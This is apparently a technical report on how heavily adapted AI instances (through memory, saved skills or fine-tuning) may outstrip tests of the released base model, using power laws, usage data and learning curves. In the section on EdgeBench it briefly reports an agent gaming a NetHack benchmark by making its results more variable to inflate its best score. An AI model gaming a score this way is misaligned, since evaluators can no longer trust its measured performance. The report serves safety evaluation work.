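# Estimating the Capability of the Most Heavily Adapted AI Instances

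## Adapted AI instances and the question of the most capable one

Users and organisations can adapt an AI model after its release by letting it accumulate notes on past work, giving it saved procedures and tools, or training it further on their own data. The adapted model then behaves somewhat differently from the one the developer released. Most users change little, but a few may adapt their copy thousands of times more than the typical user does. Estimating the capability of the most heavily adapted instances means working out what those few copies can do. This matters for AI safety because safeguards based on tests of the model as released may not account for them. Much of the mathematics comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers and insurers use for floods, storms and other rare large events.

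### How one model becomes many systems

A large language model produces text by a calculation over billions of numbers, its weights, which the developer sets during training. The weights normally stay as they are after release, and nothing from one conversation reaches the next unless some other part of the system stores it and puts it back into the model's input. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, trace the recurring errors of AI agents partly to this statelessness. (An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a terminal, so that it can carry out a task as well as answer a question.)

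Stored memory lets a system use past experience without changing its weights. The system records what happened, searches those notes when it gets a new task, and adds the relevant ones to the input. The simplest memories hold plain records of past work. More elaborate ones correct the records afterwards, and the most advanced that Luo and colleagues describe compress many records into general rules. These rules affect capability most directly because they can help with tasks the system has never encountered.

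Much of what consumer products store is personal detail. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that builds each ChatGPT user's memory from many past chats, for hundreds of millions of users and over histories of several years. Its examples are a user's camera equipment and taste in hotels. Such facts make answers fit the user better, but they probably do little for hard problems. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a feature of the same name that is meant to improve agents' work. On a schedule, it reviews an agent's past sessions for recurring mistakes and useful workflows, then rewrites the memory accordingly. Harvey, a company that uses it for legal drafting, saw completion rates rise about sixfold in its own tests. Anthropic doesn't give the starting rate, but it must have been about 17 percent or less for a sixfold rise to be possible, so the agents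 had been failing most of the time.

Saved skills and tools add procedures to the notes. The Decoder's *OpenAI upgrades Responses API with features built specifically for long-running AI agents* describes skills as reusable bundles of instructions, scripts and files that an agent loads when a task needs them. How much skills and tools matter depends on how unfamiliar the work is to the base model. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) describes C3 AI, a software company whose in-house type system appears in no public training data. Looking up documents alone gave an 11 percent pass rate on the company's coding test. With agents and tools, frontier models reached around 60 percent but took roughly two minutes per response.

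Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on a customer's data. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes a service that lets outsiders do this with a few lines of code. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers customers both training on labelled examples and reinforcement learning, in which reward signals steer the model. According to Lorica, Thomson Reuters goes further by taking a model whose weights anyone can download, continuing the original training on its own data and then adding several later stages. OpenAI, by contrast, closed self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations in May 2026 and will accept no new jobs after early January 2027, though existing tuned models will run until OpenAI retires their base models.

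Whether an instance stores its experience in notes or in weights affects how well anyone can later find out what it has absorbed. A developer can read, correct or delete a written memory entry. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that experience spread across weights is much harder to locate or remove, but works without any search step and may generalise beyond the episodes that produced it. Written memory degrades as the store grows, because stale and conflicting entries crowd the search results and the search can miss useful old notes.

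Continual training on live use can change the model for all users at once. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, describes a cycle that turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights and releases a new version as often as every five hours. All users get the same series of versions, so the cycle shifts their common starting point without widening the gap between customers. Cursor is also exploring versions for particular organisations, which would widen that gap.

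### What a test of the base model measures

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, write an agent at step t as

A_t = (Θ_t, M_t, T_t, W_t)

where Θ stands for the weights, M for memory, T for tools and skills, and W for the workflow rules that route work between components. After an episode the system may select an update, and the update turns A_t into A_(t+1). A capability test before release measures the starting state, A_0. Apart from users who have kept memory off and added nothing, nobody is running A_0.

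The gap can be large even when the weights never change. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 on 97 simulated customer-service tasks at a bank, four times each. One version of the agent retained nothing between attempts. The other wrote a short rule after each task, and if it had failed, it was shown the correct sequence of actions before writing the rule. On the first attempt, the two versions solved 22 and 26 tasks. By the fourth, the version with memory solved 48, while the other had stayed flat. Over all four attempts, the success rate was 0.397 with memory and 0.248 without. Part of this gain comes from repetition, since the agent met each task again, in a fresh conversation, after its solution had passed through the memory. The authors also work for the company that makes the memory system. Still, a test on the first attempt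 alone would have shown almost no difference between two versions that differed widely by the fourth.

An adapted instance can be stronger than its base model at some tasks and weaker at others, so the base model's score is not a floor. Lorica reports that when Thomson Reuters tried a light form of fine-tuning, performance on the targeted tasks improved but other abilities got worse. Finding out where an instance is stronger or weaker requires testing it and the base model on the same tasks. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) shows how to make such a comparison for safety. It runs the same base model with and without memory, under the same settings, and attributes an unsafe response to memory only if the run without memory is safe and the unsafe content traces back to a retrieved entry.

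Common benchmarks seldom vary the skills and memories an agent has accumulated. In *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions*, Qian, Yu and colleagues (2026) consider a software tool that changes its interface. A light user's agent may recover after one failed call, while a power user's agent, with many saved skills written for the old interface, may fail across unrelated tasks. They audited 15 public benchmark protocols and found none that applied one fixed change to agents with different histories and then measured how the effects spread. They want safety tests repeated after adaptation, because a new skill or memory can make a certified agent unsafe.

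### Instances, fleets and tails

An instance is one user's or organisation's copy of a deployed AI system, with its own memory, skills or trained weights. Agents that share such adaptations belong to the same instance, so a firm whose hundred agents read and write a single memory has one instance. The fleet is the set of all instances built on the same base model.

Adaptation volume is how much experience or training an instance has received since it diverged from the common base model, measured in a stated unit such as hours of agent work. It is easy to undercount because an instance can gain experience second-hand. Tablan and colleagues let Mistral Large, a weaker model, read the memory that Claude Sonnet 5 had built. Mistral Large's success rate rose from 0.064 to 0.289 with no practice of its own, so a log of its working hours would not have included the experience it gained from that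 memory.

Capability here means an instance's expected score on a named set of tasks, so a single lucky run does not establish it. The tasks have to be named because an instance that has spent a year on tax returns may be the best in the fleet at tax work but ordinary at chemistry. A capability threshold is the level at which a developer or regulator requires further safeguards. For example, a developer might restrict access to any system that completes more than a set share of tasks that involve breaking into computer networks.

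Three statistical terms describe the upper end of a fleet. Suppose ten instances have volumes of 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8, 20 and 400 hours. The share above a level is the fraction of instances that exceed it. Two of the ten exceed 10 hours, so the share above 10 hours is 0.2. A quantile is the level that corresponds to a given fraction. The 0.9 quantile is the lowest level that at least nine-tenths of the instances do not exceed, here 20 hours, and the 0.5 quantile, or median, is 3 hours. The tail is the part of the distribution above some high level. Above 10 hours, it consists of the instances at 20 and 400 hours. The other eight volumes would not have led anyone to expect the 400.

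In a large fleet, even a high quantile of capability can be well below that of the most capable instance. In a fleet of a million instances, about 1,000 are above the 0.999 quantile.

### Three forms of the question

Let N be the number of instances in the fleet and T the capability threshold. Let c_i be the capability of instance i on the chosen tasks. The question "How capable are the most adapted instances?" can mean three things.

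The top instance's current capability is the largest of c_1, ..., c_N. This is a property of one existing system, and a developer who knew which system it was could measure it immediately.

A developer may instead need to know how many instances exceed the threshold, i.e. have c_i > T. This count is above zero exactly when the top instance exceeds T, but the two measures support different decisions, because a developer can examine one account by hand but not 3,000. Even a precise measurement of the top instance does not show how many others are nearly as capable.

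The remaining form of the question is how capable the top instance will be when the fleet is larger or older. Those instances do not exist yet, so no test can settle this today, and the answer has to be a forecast with a range. New users add chances of an extreme case even if usage patterns stay the same, whereas time raises the volume of the instances already there. It is unclear when this ageing stops. Fine-tuned weights at OpenAI go out of service with their base model, but written memory can move to a successor, as the transfer between Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large suggests. An instance might then carry years of experience into a stronger model.

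### An example fleet

We can work through all three forms with the same example, an invented fleet of 1,000,000 instances. Two formulas describe the fleet, and their parameters are made up for illustration.

The distribution of adaptation volume is

share of instances with volume above v hours = v^(-1.5), for v of at least 1.

The minimum is thus one hour per instance. The share above 4 hours is 4^(-1.5), or one in eight, and the share above 16 hours is one in 64. Each fourfold increase in hours leaves one-eighth as many instances. Statisticians call this pattern a power law and the exponent, here 1.5, its tail index. A smaller index means a heavier tail, with more instances at very high hours.

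The second formula is a learning curve, which gives the capability that goes with a volume:

score as a fraction of its ceiling = 1/(1 + (100/v)^0.5).

The ceiling is the score an instance would approach with unlimited adaptation. The formula gives half the ceiling at 100 hours, and the exponent of 0.5 makes the score rise gradually. The capability threshold is 0.8 of the ceiling.

The form of this curve has some experimental support. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) fitted the same expression, with free values for the ceiling, the halfway time and the exponent, to the scores of agents working on 134 long tasks, and the fitted curve closely matched the average scores. That study measured hours spent on a single task, mostly 12 and at most 72, while the example fleet's hours cover a working lifetime across many tasks. Applying the curve to the fleet is therefore an assumption.

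The example also simplifies by making each instance's score depend only on volume and always rise with it, so the most adapted instance is automatically the most capable. In a real fleet, one user may spend 1,000 hours on routine requests while another spends 200 hours on difficult ones with careful corrections, and the second user's instance could well be more capable.

There are two strategies for estimating how capable the top instances in a fleet are. One is to test a random sample of instances and extrapolate from its highest scores, usually by fitting the generalized Pareto distribution, a family of curves that describes how far observations exceed a high cut-off. The other is to test every instance above a chosen adaptation volume. A random sample of 1,000 from the example fleet has one chance in a thousand of containing the top instance, so the first strategy depends on the fitted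 curve being accurate beyond the sampled scores. The second needs no curve for the instances it tests, but it finds the most capable one only if recorded volume tracks capability closely enough for that instance to be above the chosen volume.

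## How unevenly adaptation is spread across users

In the example fleet, adaptation volume follows a power law, so a few instances accumulate thousands of times more adaptation than the typical one. Public data on real AI products can test this assumption only indirectly, because they measure usage and spending, and heavy use does not always leave an instance heavily adapted.

### The power law and its consequences

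The example fleet's formula is one case of the general power law, which starts at a level m and has tail index α:

share of instances with volume above v = (v/m)^(-α), for v of at least m.

If the law holds over the whole range, from the least adapted instance upwards, statisticians call it a Pareto distribution.

To find the volume that only a fraction p of instances exceed, set the share equal to p and solve for v:

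v_p = m × p^(-1/α).

In the example fleet, m is one hour and α is 1.5. The median is therefore 0.5^(-1/1.5), or 1.59 hours, and the 99.9th percentile is 100 hours. The one-in-a-million level, which one instance in the fleet exceeds on average, is 10,000 hours. The actual maximum varies by chance, and in about 37 percent of fleets drawn from this distribution, no instance would reach 10,000 hours.

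The mean is mα/(α-1), or 3 hours, almost twice the median. The part of a Pareto distribution above any level v is itself a Pareto distribution that starts at v, so the instances above v have a mean of vα/(α-1). This gives the share of all adaptation that the top instances hold. The top fraction p contributes p × v_p × α/(α-1) to the fleet's mean. Dividing by the mean itself leaves p × p^(-1/α), so

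share of the total held by the top fraction p = p^(1-1/α).

When α is 1.5, the exponent is one-third, so the top 10 percent of instances account for 46 percent of all hours. The top 1,000 instances, which are 0.1 percent of the fleet, account for 10 percent.

These formulas hold only when α is above 1. If we group volumes into tenfold bands, such as 1 to 10 hours and 10 to 100 hours, each band has 10^(-α) times as many instances as the band below it but ten times the hours per instance, so it adds 10^(1-α) times as much to the mean. This factor is 0.32 when α is 1.5, so the contributions shrink quickly, but when α is 1 or less they never shrink and the mean is infinite. The variance is infinite when α is 2 or less, because it depends on squared volumes, for which the factor is 10^(2-α).

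The example fleet thus has a finite mean and an infinite variance. Any actual fleet has finite totals, but in practice an infinite variance means that the average of a random sample settles slowly as the sample grows, because it depends on whether the sample includes one of the most heavily adapted instances. With α at 1.5, halving the typical error takes about eight times as many instances, instead of the usual four times.

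### What usage data imply

Most of the public data count tokens, the words and fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, by Liu, Qiu and colleagues, analysed sampled records from GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, for 3.2 million US users in the first week of June 2026. The median user accounted for 3.2 million prompt tokens (text that the model reads) and the 90th-percentile user for 38 million. In Jellyfish's *Is “tokenmaxxing” cost effective?* (2026), which covers 12,000 developers at 200 companies in the first quarter of 2026, the median developer used 51 million tokens a month and the 90th-percentile developer about 380 million.

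Other companies publish the share of usage that comes from their heaviest users. *The asymmetry of token consumption* (Hollick) reports that the top 10 percent of Cursor's users consumed nearly two-thirds of all tokens over four weeks. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 29 of 2,412 clients on Alibaba's cloud service sent 90 percent of the requests to one model. A client there may be a whole application with many users, so this concentration is hard to compare with Cursor's.

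Spending is somewhat less concentrated. *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps* (Moore, 2026), from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, reports that the top 10 percent of spenders make about half of the AI purchases observed on US consumer cards. A Chinese-language account of the same data, APPSO's *95%的人不愿为AI付费，1%的超级玩家养活AI圈* (2026), adds that the top 1 percent of payers account for 19.5 percent of spending and the bottom half for 16.6 percent. The top 1 percent spend $903 a month on average, while the median payer spends $25.

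*Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger set of card records, covering 174 million US consumers. It found that 2.9 percent of them paid for at least one of four major AI services in April 2026, nearly all on plans costing $30 a month or less. Two subscribers on the same $20 plan may differ a hundredfold in use, but card data would show the same spending for both. The $903 a month must come mostly from other purchases. APPSO lists automation and design tools such as n8n, Manus and Figma among the top payers' purchases, so their spending is spread over several companies' products and does not measure how much any one instance is used.

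If a Pareto law held across all users, each of these figures would determine α. By the formula for v_p, the 90th percentile is 5^(1/α) times the median. For Copilot the ratio is 11.9, so α is ln 5/ln 11.9, or 0.65. For Cursor, solving 0.1^(1-1/α) = 0.66 gives an α of about 1.2. For the top 1 percent of payers, solving 0.01^(1-1/α) = 0.195 gives 1.55.

| Source | Who and what | Figure | Implied α |
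| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues | Copilot users, prompt tokens in a week | 90th percentile 11.9 times the median | 0.65 |
| Jellyfish | Developers, tokens in a month | 90th percentile 7.5 times the median | 0.80 |
| Xiang and colleagues | Alibaba clients, requests to one model | Top 1.2% made 90% | 1.02 |
| Hollick | Cursor users, tokens in four weeks | Top 10% used nearly two-thirds | 1.2 |
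| Moore | US payers, card spending | Top 10% made about half | 1.43 |
| APPSO | US payers, card spending | Top 1% made 19.5% | 1.55 |

The lowest value of α, 0.65, cannot be right for Copilot's heaviest users. It would put the one-in-a-million user at about 1,900 trillion prompt tokens a week, whereas all 3.2 million users together used 45 trillion.

### Why ratios from the bulk mislead

The median and the 90th percentile don't reflect how much the top tenth of users consume. If the 100,000 heaviest Copilot users had each consumed a hundred times as much, neither figure would have changed. Top shares count the heaviest users but group them with many others. The top 10 percent of a million instances is 100,000 instances, most of them nowhere near the extreme. A top share is also a fraction of the total, which depends on the lightest users and, in the spending data, on the price of a basic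 subscription.

If one Pareto law covered the whole range, α would be the same wherever anyone measured it, but in the spending data it rises towards the top. The bottom half's share implies an α of 1.35, the top 10 percent's share 1.43 and the top 1 percent's share 1.55. The rise is larger in Jellyfish's estimates of monthly token cost, which are $52 at the median, $227 at the 75th percentile and $691 at the 90th. The median and 75th percentile imply an α of 0.47, while the 75th and 90th imply 0.82. In both data sets, the tail is therefore thinner than the bulk would suggest. The published figures don't go high enough to show where α stops rising.

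### Testing for a power law

A proper test needs the individual volumes. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, set out a procedure that begins by discarding everything below a level m and estimating α from the n volumes that remain:

estimated α = n / (sum of ln(v_i/m)).

This is the Hill estimator. It is the reciprocal of the average distance above m on a logarithmic scale, and its standard error is roughly α/√n. (Clauset and colleagues use α for the exponent of the density, which is one larger than the tail index.) Of the ten instances in the earlier tail example, six exceed 2 hours, with volumes of 3, 4, 5, 8, 20 and 400 hours. Dividing each volume by 2 and summing the natural logarithms gives 11.0, so the estimate is 6/11.0, or 0.55, with a standard error of 0.22. Without the 400-hour instance, the estimate would be 0.88. Six observations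 are too few, and Clauset and colleagues suggest at least 50.

Many analysts have instead estimated the tail index by fitting a straight line to a histogram on logarithmic axes. Clauset and colleagues tested two versions of this method on 10,000 simulated values with a true tail index of 1.5 and got estimates of 0.39 and 0.19, while the Hill estimator gave 1.50.

The level m should be high enough to keep the bulk of the distribution out of the fit, but no higher, because raising it discards data. For each candidate m, the procedure fits a power law and finds the largest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative distributions. It then keeps the m with the smallest such gap. In simulations, this worked well with about 1,000 or more observations in the tail.

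The formula for α returns a number for any data, so an estimate does not show that the power law is correct. Clauset and colleagues therefore generate many artificial data sets from the fitted law, fit a power law to each, and count how often the gap between the data and the fit is larger than it is for the real data. They reject the power law if this happens in 10 percent of cases or fewer. Otherwise, they compare it with rival distributions by testing which makes the observed data more probable and whether the difference is too large to be chance.

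The most important alternative to a power law is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of volume follows a bell curve. It is a natural candidate because it arises when each user's activity grows or shrinks by random percentages over time. Its upper tail can look like a power law over a wide range, but it falls off increasingly fast at higher volumes. With 100 observations, the goodness-of-fit test of Clauset and colleagues could not rule out a power law even when the data came from a lognormal or an exponential distribution.

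The spending data do not fit a single lognormal, although their rising index might seem to favour one. A lognormal's spread (the standard deviation of the logarithm) should also be constant, but the same three shares imply spreads of 0.97, 1.28 and 1.47. The spending tail is therefore heavier than that of a lognormal fitted to the bulk of the data, and lighter than that of a Pareto law fitted to the same bulk. Copilot's tail is lighter than both. A lognormal through Copilot's median and 90th percentile would have a mean of 21 million prompt tokens per user, but the actual mean was about 14 million.

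A much better data set for the full test is already public. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) releases a year of records from a platform that runs AI models for its customers, covering 6.1 billion requests from 314,970 anonymised users. The records are unsampled and include token counts for each request. The paper describes a sparse tail of users who send very many requests, but doesn't fit a distribution to it. Nixon and colleagues suspect that some of these users are automated applications or services that pass on other people's requests. An analyst would need to separate those out before treating the heaviest accounts as single instances.

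### What the choice changes at the extreme

A developer with complete logs can look up today's largest volume without using a curve. The choice of curve matters when the developer has only a sample or wants to forecast the largest volume in a larger fleet.

In the example fleet, 1,000 instances have more than 100 hours. A Hill estimate from them would have a standard error of about 0.05, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 7,600 to 13,600 hours for the one-in-a-million level. Choosing the wrong family of distributions causes a larger error. A lognormal with the same 99th and 99.9th percentiles as the example fleet has a one-in-a-million level of 2,800 hours instead of 10,000. A lognormal that matches the median and the 99.9th percentile has a level of only 930 hours. On the example's learning curve, an instance needs 1,600 hours to reach the capability threshold, so a developer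 who trusted the second lognormal would expect the top instance to fall short.

For Copilot, a lognormal through the median and the 90th percentile puts the one-in-a-million user at 31 billion prompt tokens a week. A Pareto law through the same two points gives a figure about 60,000 times higher.

The time each call takes helps rule out the higher figure. The median Copilot call took 5.3 seconds and read 68,000 tokens, so an agent making such calls nonstop for a week would read 7.8 billion. The extreme user predicted by the lognormal would need four such agents, and the one predicted by the Pareto law would need about 240,000. A user can exceed one agent's volume by running several at once, so the number of parallel agents is the quantity to watch. Running agents in parallel is already normal for heavy users. Hollick found that 86.6 percent of Cursor's most engaged users had started a new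 agent chat while another agent was running, and 40.4 percent had done so with at least two others running.

Budgets, rate limits and the age of the product also limit the largest users, and a developer could deliberately set a ceiling. For such cases, Clauset and colleagues consider a power law with an exponential cutoff as an alternative. Suppose such a limit multiplies the example fleet's share above v hours by e^(-v/2000), where 2,000 hours is about one working year. The share above 100 hours falls by only 5 percent, which would be hard to notice in a sample, but the one-in-a-million level drops from 10,000 hours to 3,300.

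### Use as a measure of adaptation

Even a perfect fit to token counts would describe only how heavily people use a product. Token counts exaggerate the amount of new experience because an agent resends its accumulated history to the model with every call. If each call adds the same amount of text, the prompt tokens over n calls total in proportion to 1 + 2 + ... + n, or roughly n²/2, so a session with ten times as many calls records about a hundred times as many prompt tokens. Liu and colleagues found that about 90 percent of Copilot's prompt tokens within a session came from a cache, which means the system had already processed that text. When a session's history grows too long, the agent summarises it or drops older messages, and in the median case this removed 73 percent of the prompt.

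The choice of unit affects the tail index as well as the totals. Squaring a volume halves its index, so prompt tokens make a tail look heavier than a count of calls would. Among Copilot's users in a single week, the ratio of the 90th percentile to the median implies an α of 0.65 for prompt tokens, 0.75 for tokens the model wrote, 0.84 for turns (each a user message and all the agent's work in response), and 1.16 for sessions. These differences are nearly as large as those between Copilot and the consumer spending data.

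Heavy token use is also a poor measure of work done. Jellyfish found that the top tenth of developers by token use spent about 69 million tokens on each accepted code change, compared with 7 million for the median developer, but completed only about twice as many changes.

A more basic problem is that most use adds nothing to the model's memory. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) examined the donated ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The histories contained 1,086,489 prompts and 7,051 memory entries, or one entry for every 154 prompts. More than a quarter of the users had no entries, perhaps because some had turned memory off. Most entries were personal details that do little to help with hard problems.

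*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a higher rate among 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, with 2,050 memory updates in 22,971 exchanges. It counted only conversations with at least one update, so the rate over all conversations must be lower. Fifteen of the 80 users had no updates. Both studies cover the older ChatGPT memory, which saved separate entries during a chat. OpenAI's newer background process may retain more from the same amount of use.

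Usage figures can miss other adaptation besides memory imported from another instance. A company can fine-tune a model on years of its own documents before any employee has typed a prompt. When an organisation's staff share one memory, per-user counts divide its usage among them, so the shared instance may be much more heavily adapted than any one user's count suggests.

A better log would record what persists. For written memory, it would count the entries an instance adds, revises or deletes, and how often later tasks retrieve them. For skills, it would record each saved version and each use, and for fine-tuning, the number of training examples and steps. It would give one identifier to everything that shares a memory, and keep the history of any copied memory or weights. Some of this is already practical. Dash and colleagues found that each ChatGPT memory update appeared as a separate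 event in users' exportable data, and they could trace each update to the message that triggered it. The trace from Nixon and colleagues records how many tokens in each request came from a cache, so an analyst can subtract the re-read tokens, but it has no record of memory.

Hours of agent work would still be a usable unit if the log included only hours with memory or training switched on, and the count went back to zero when a user wiped the instance's memory and removed its other adaptations. An account with 5,000 hours of use and an empty memory would then have a volume of zero.

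## How capability grows with adaptation, and why the scale matters

Heavy adaptation matters for safety only if it makes an instance much more capable. Depending on the learning curve, an instance with 10,000 hours of adaptation may be far more capable than one with 100 hours, or barely better. Without that curve, nobody can infer how capable the most heavily adapted instances are from how much adaptation they have had.

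In the example fleet, an instance needs 1,600 hours to reach the capability threshold. The share of instances above 1,600 hours is 1600^(-1.5), or one in 64,000, so about 16 of the million instances exceed the threshold. This count depends heavily on the curve, whose form comes from a single experiment.

### Steady gains in EdgeBench

The 134 long tasks in *EdgeBench* include large software projects, the reconstruction of a gravitational-wave signal from detector data, and mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The agent repeatedly submits its work to a separate grading system, which returns scores or error messages from tests the agent can't see. ByteDance ran two OpenAI models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and two Chinese models, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each model had three 12-hour runs on every task, which produced 402 learning curves per model.

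The curve that ByteDance fitted to each model's average has the same form as the example fleet's. It is a log-sigmoid, an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of time:

S(t) = Smax/(1 + (tmid/t)^β)

S(t) is the best score so far after t hours, Smax the ceiling, tmid the halfway time and β the exponent, which sets how steeply the score rises. The fitted values differ considerably between models:

| Model | Ceiling (of 100) | β | tmid (hours) | Score at 12 hours |
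| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55 | 0.93 | 0.8 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60 | 0.53 | 0.9 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 52 | 0.49 | 1.2 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 63 | 0.44 | 4.8 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 34 | 0.93 | 0.9 | 31.0 |

After 12 hours, Claude Opus 4.8 was close to its ceiling, but GLM-5.1 had reached only about 60 percent of its own, so the estimate of GLM-5.1's ceiling is mostly extrapolation.

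The curve explains at least 99.7 percent of the variance in each model's average, but many curves would fit a smooth, rising average well. Forecasting is a harder test, and curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the remaining 5.5 hours with a typical error below one point. The same form also held in longer runs, one set lasting 28 hours on 80 tasks with four models and another lasting 72 hours on 18 tasks with two.

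Three other S-shaped curves fit almost as well as the log-sigmoid, with typical errors of 0.398 to 0.404 points against 0.390. *EdgeBench* uses the log-sigmoid because it follows from a simple model of learning. In that model, the parts of a task that the agent has solved help it solve the rest, so progress is fastest when about half is done. Each step up in difficulty also multiplies the amount the agent has to search, so progress follows the logarithm of time.

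The choice between these curves matters more outside the measured range. If we replace the example fleet's log-sigmoid with a Weibull curve that has the same ceiling, 100-hour midpoint and slope at the midpoint, the threshold falls at about 1,030 hours instead of 1,600, and 30 instances exceed it instead of 16. With a log-probit curve, 18 instances exceed it.

A best-so-far score can't fall, and it rises with luck as well as learning, because a longer run includes more attempts. While building the benchmark, ByteDance saw an agent exploit this in the game NetHack by making its results more variable. Its best score over 311 submissions was 1,501, while its average was 484.

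To separate learning from luck, ByteDance gave Claude Opus 4.8 12 hours on each of 17 tasks under two conditions. In one, the agent worked continuously and kept all its files and feedback. In the other, it made six two-hour attempts, starting from nothing each time, and only the best result counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 and the restarts 36.1. The 6.9-point difference is evidence that the agent used its experience, since the restarts had just as much time to get lucky.

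The smooth curve is an average over many tasks, and progress on any one task is uneven. In the gravitational-wave task, GPT-5.5 made 224 submissions, and only 27 of them raised the best score by at least 0.1 points. Its largest gain, from 52.3 to 59.7, came between the fourth and fifth hours, when it improved its model of the two merging objects. An instance's skill at one dangerous task might jump in the same way, even if its average over many tasks rises smoothly.

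### When more experience doesn't help

*EmbodiedCLBench* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a very different pattern in simulated household chores. Agents first completed basic tasks, such as putting a cup on a table, and then attempted harder ones that combined the same kinds of action. The experiment covered two models, each in four agent programs. With no practice, the agents completed 3 to 12 percent of the 100 harder tasks. After two related basic tasks, they completed 16 to 52 percent when they kept the full record of their practice, and 22 to 38 percent when they kept only a written summary of what they had learned.

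Nearly all of this gain came from the first practice task. In a follow-up with one model in two of the programs, a single basic task raised the success rate from 8–10 percent to 28–40 percent. Going from one practice task to six produced no consistent improvement. A log-sigmoid with the example fleet's exponent of 0.5 that reached half its ceiling after one task would have risen another 40 percent by the sixth.

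A likely reason is that the first practice task taught the agents how the simulator works. Huang and colleagues found that experience cut the share of impossible actions by 13 to 20 percentage points. An agent needs to learn only once which actions the simulator accepts, so it may have little left to learn from further practice on similar chores. The tasks in *EdgeBench*, by contrast, kept returning new information about unsolved problems.

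The amount learned per attempt also depends on the feedback. Tablan and colleagues, whose banking experiment with Claude Sonnet 5 appeared earlier, also tested three versions of a Mistral Large agent on the same tasks. The agent's success rate was 0.064 without memory, 0.103 when it learned only whether it had passed or failed, and 0.170 when it also received the correct actions after each failure. Of the 84 tasks that the version without memory never solved, the agent solved 22 with corrections and 5 with pass-or-fail feedback alone.

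Those gains were not fully stable. When Mistral Large had learned from corrections and solved a task, it solved the same task on the next attempt only 65 percent of the time. The version given verdicts alone learned fewer solutions, but it solved a task again 88 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 with corrections did so 83 percent of the time.

Accumulated memory can make an agent worse. Luo and colleagues cite research in which unrestricted memory growth harmed agents because errors spread through the store. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* describes a related failure, in which an agent repeatedly extracts lessons from its experience and feeds them back into its memory. The first round can help, but later rounds make performance collapse. The paper also reports that raw records of past work can hurt performance on new tasks where more general lessons do not. Summarising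 an agent's context can also lose information. Tablan and colleagues cite work by Zahn and Chana in which it lost 60 percent of the facts.

A plateau or decline would change which instances are most capable. If gains in the example fleet stopped at 1,000 hours, the 32 instances above that volume would all score 0.76 and none would reach the threshold. If capability fell beyond 1,000 hours, the most capable instances would be those near 1,000 hours, and a developer who tested only the few instances with the largest volumes would miss them.

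### A proposed scaling law for memory

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* proposes a law that could account for both steady gains and plateaus. It considers four resources: the agent's experience, the size of its memory, the amount it can read for each query, and the computing budget for writing and maintaining the memory. Excess error is the gap between the agent's error and the lowest error its base model could reach with unlimited resources. The proposal is that the scarcest resource determines this gap:

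excess error ≈ the largest of a_j × x_j^(-k_j)

Here x_j is the amount of resource j, and a_j and k_j are positive constants for that resource. While experience is the scarcest resource, excess error falls as a power of experience. This agrees with the log-sigmoid near its ceiling, where the remaining shortfall is roughly proportional to t^(-β). Once another resource becomes scarcer, more experience stops helping until that resource grows too.

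A simple case shows where such an exponent could come from. Suppose each query needs one piece of knowledge, and the i-th most popular piece is needed with frequency proportional to i^(-1.5). If the memory holds the K most popular pieces, the share of queries that can't be answered falls roughly as K^(-0.5), so quadrupling the memory cuts failures by about half.

The law is still a hypothesis. Its exponents and the ranges over which they hold have to be measured, and the curves that introduce it are synthetic. One result in *EdgeBench* fits the idea that reading capacity matters. On 42 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 4.4 points higher after 12 hours when it could read up to a million tokens at a time instead of 200,000. If the law holds, a product's memory limit would affect its heaviest users first, because they have the most experience to store, and the tail of capability could be much shorter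 than the tail of volume.

### The same tail on three scales

If capability follows a log-sigmoid and volume follows a power law, we can work out the tail of capability exactly. Statisticians describe a tail by its shape parameter ξ, which is positive for a heavy tail, zero for an exponential tail and negative for a tail that ends at a finite limit.

Let y be the score as a fraction of its ceiling, and v0 the volume at which y is one-half. The learning curve is

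y = 1/(1 + (v0/v)^β).

The odds are y/(1-y), so a score of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4. Rearranging the learning curve gives

odds = (v/v0)^β.

An instance therefore has odds above w when its volume is above v0 × w^(1/β). Putting this volume into the power law, which starts at m and has tail index α, gives

share with odds above w = (v0/m)^(-α) × w^(-α/β).

This is another power law, with tail index α/β. Its shape parameter is the reciprocal of that index, so **ξ = β/α on the odds scale**.

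For the log-odds scale, write x for the logarithm of w. Since w = e^x, the same formula becomes

share with log-odds above x = (v0/m)^(-α) × e^(-αx/β).

The share now falls exponentially, so **ξ = 0 on the log-odds scale**.

The score itself can't go above its ceiling. A score within a small distance d of the ceiling means odds above (1-d)/d, or about 1/d. Substituting this for w gives

share within d of the ceiling ≈ (v0/m)^(-α) × d^(α/β).

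In a tail with a finite limit, the share within d of that limit is proportional to d^(-1/ξ). Matching the exponents gives ξ = -β/α on the bounded score.

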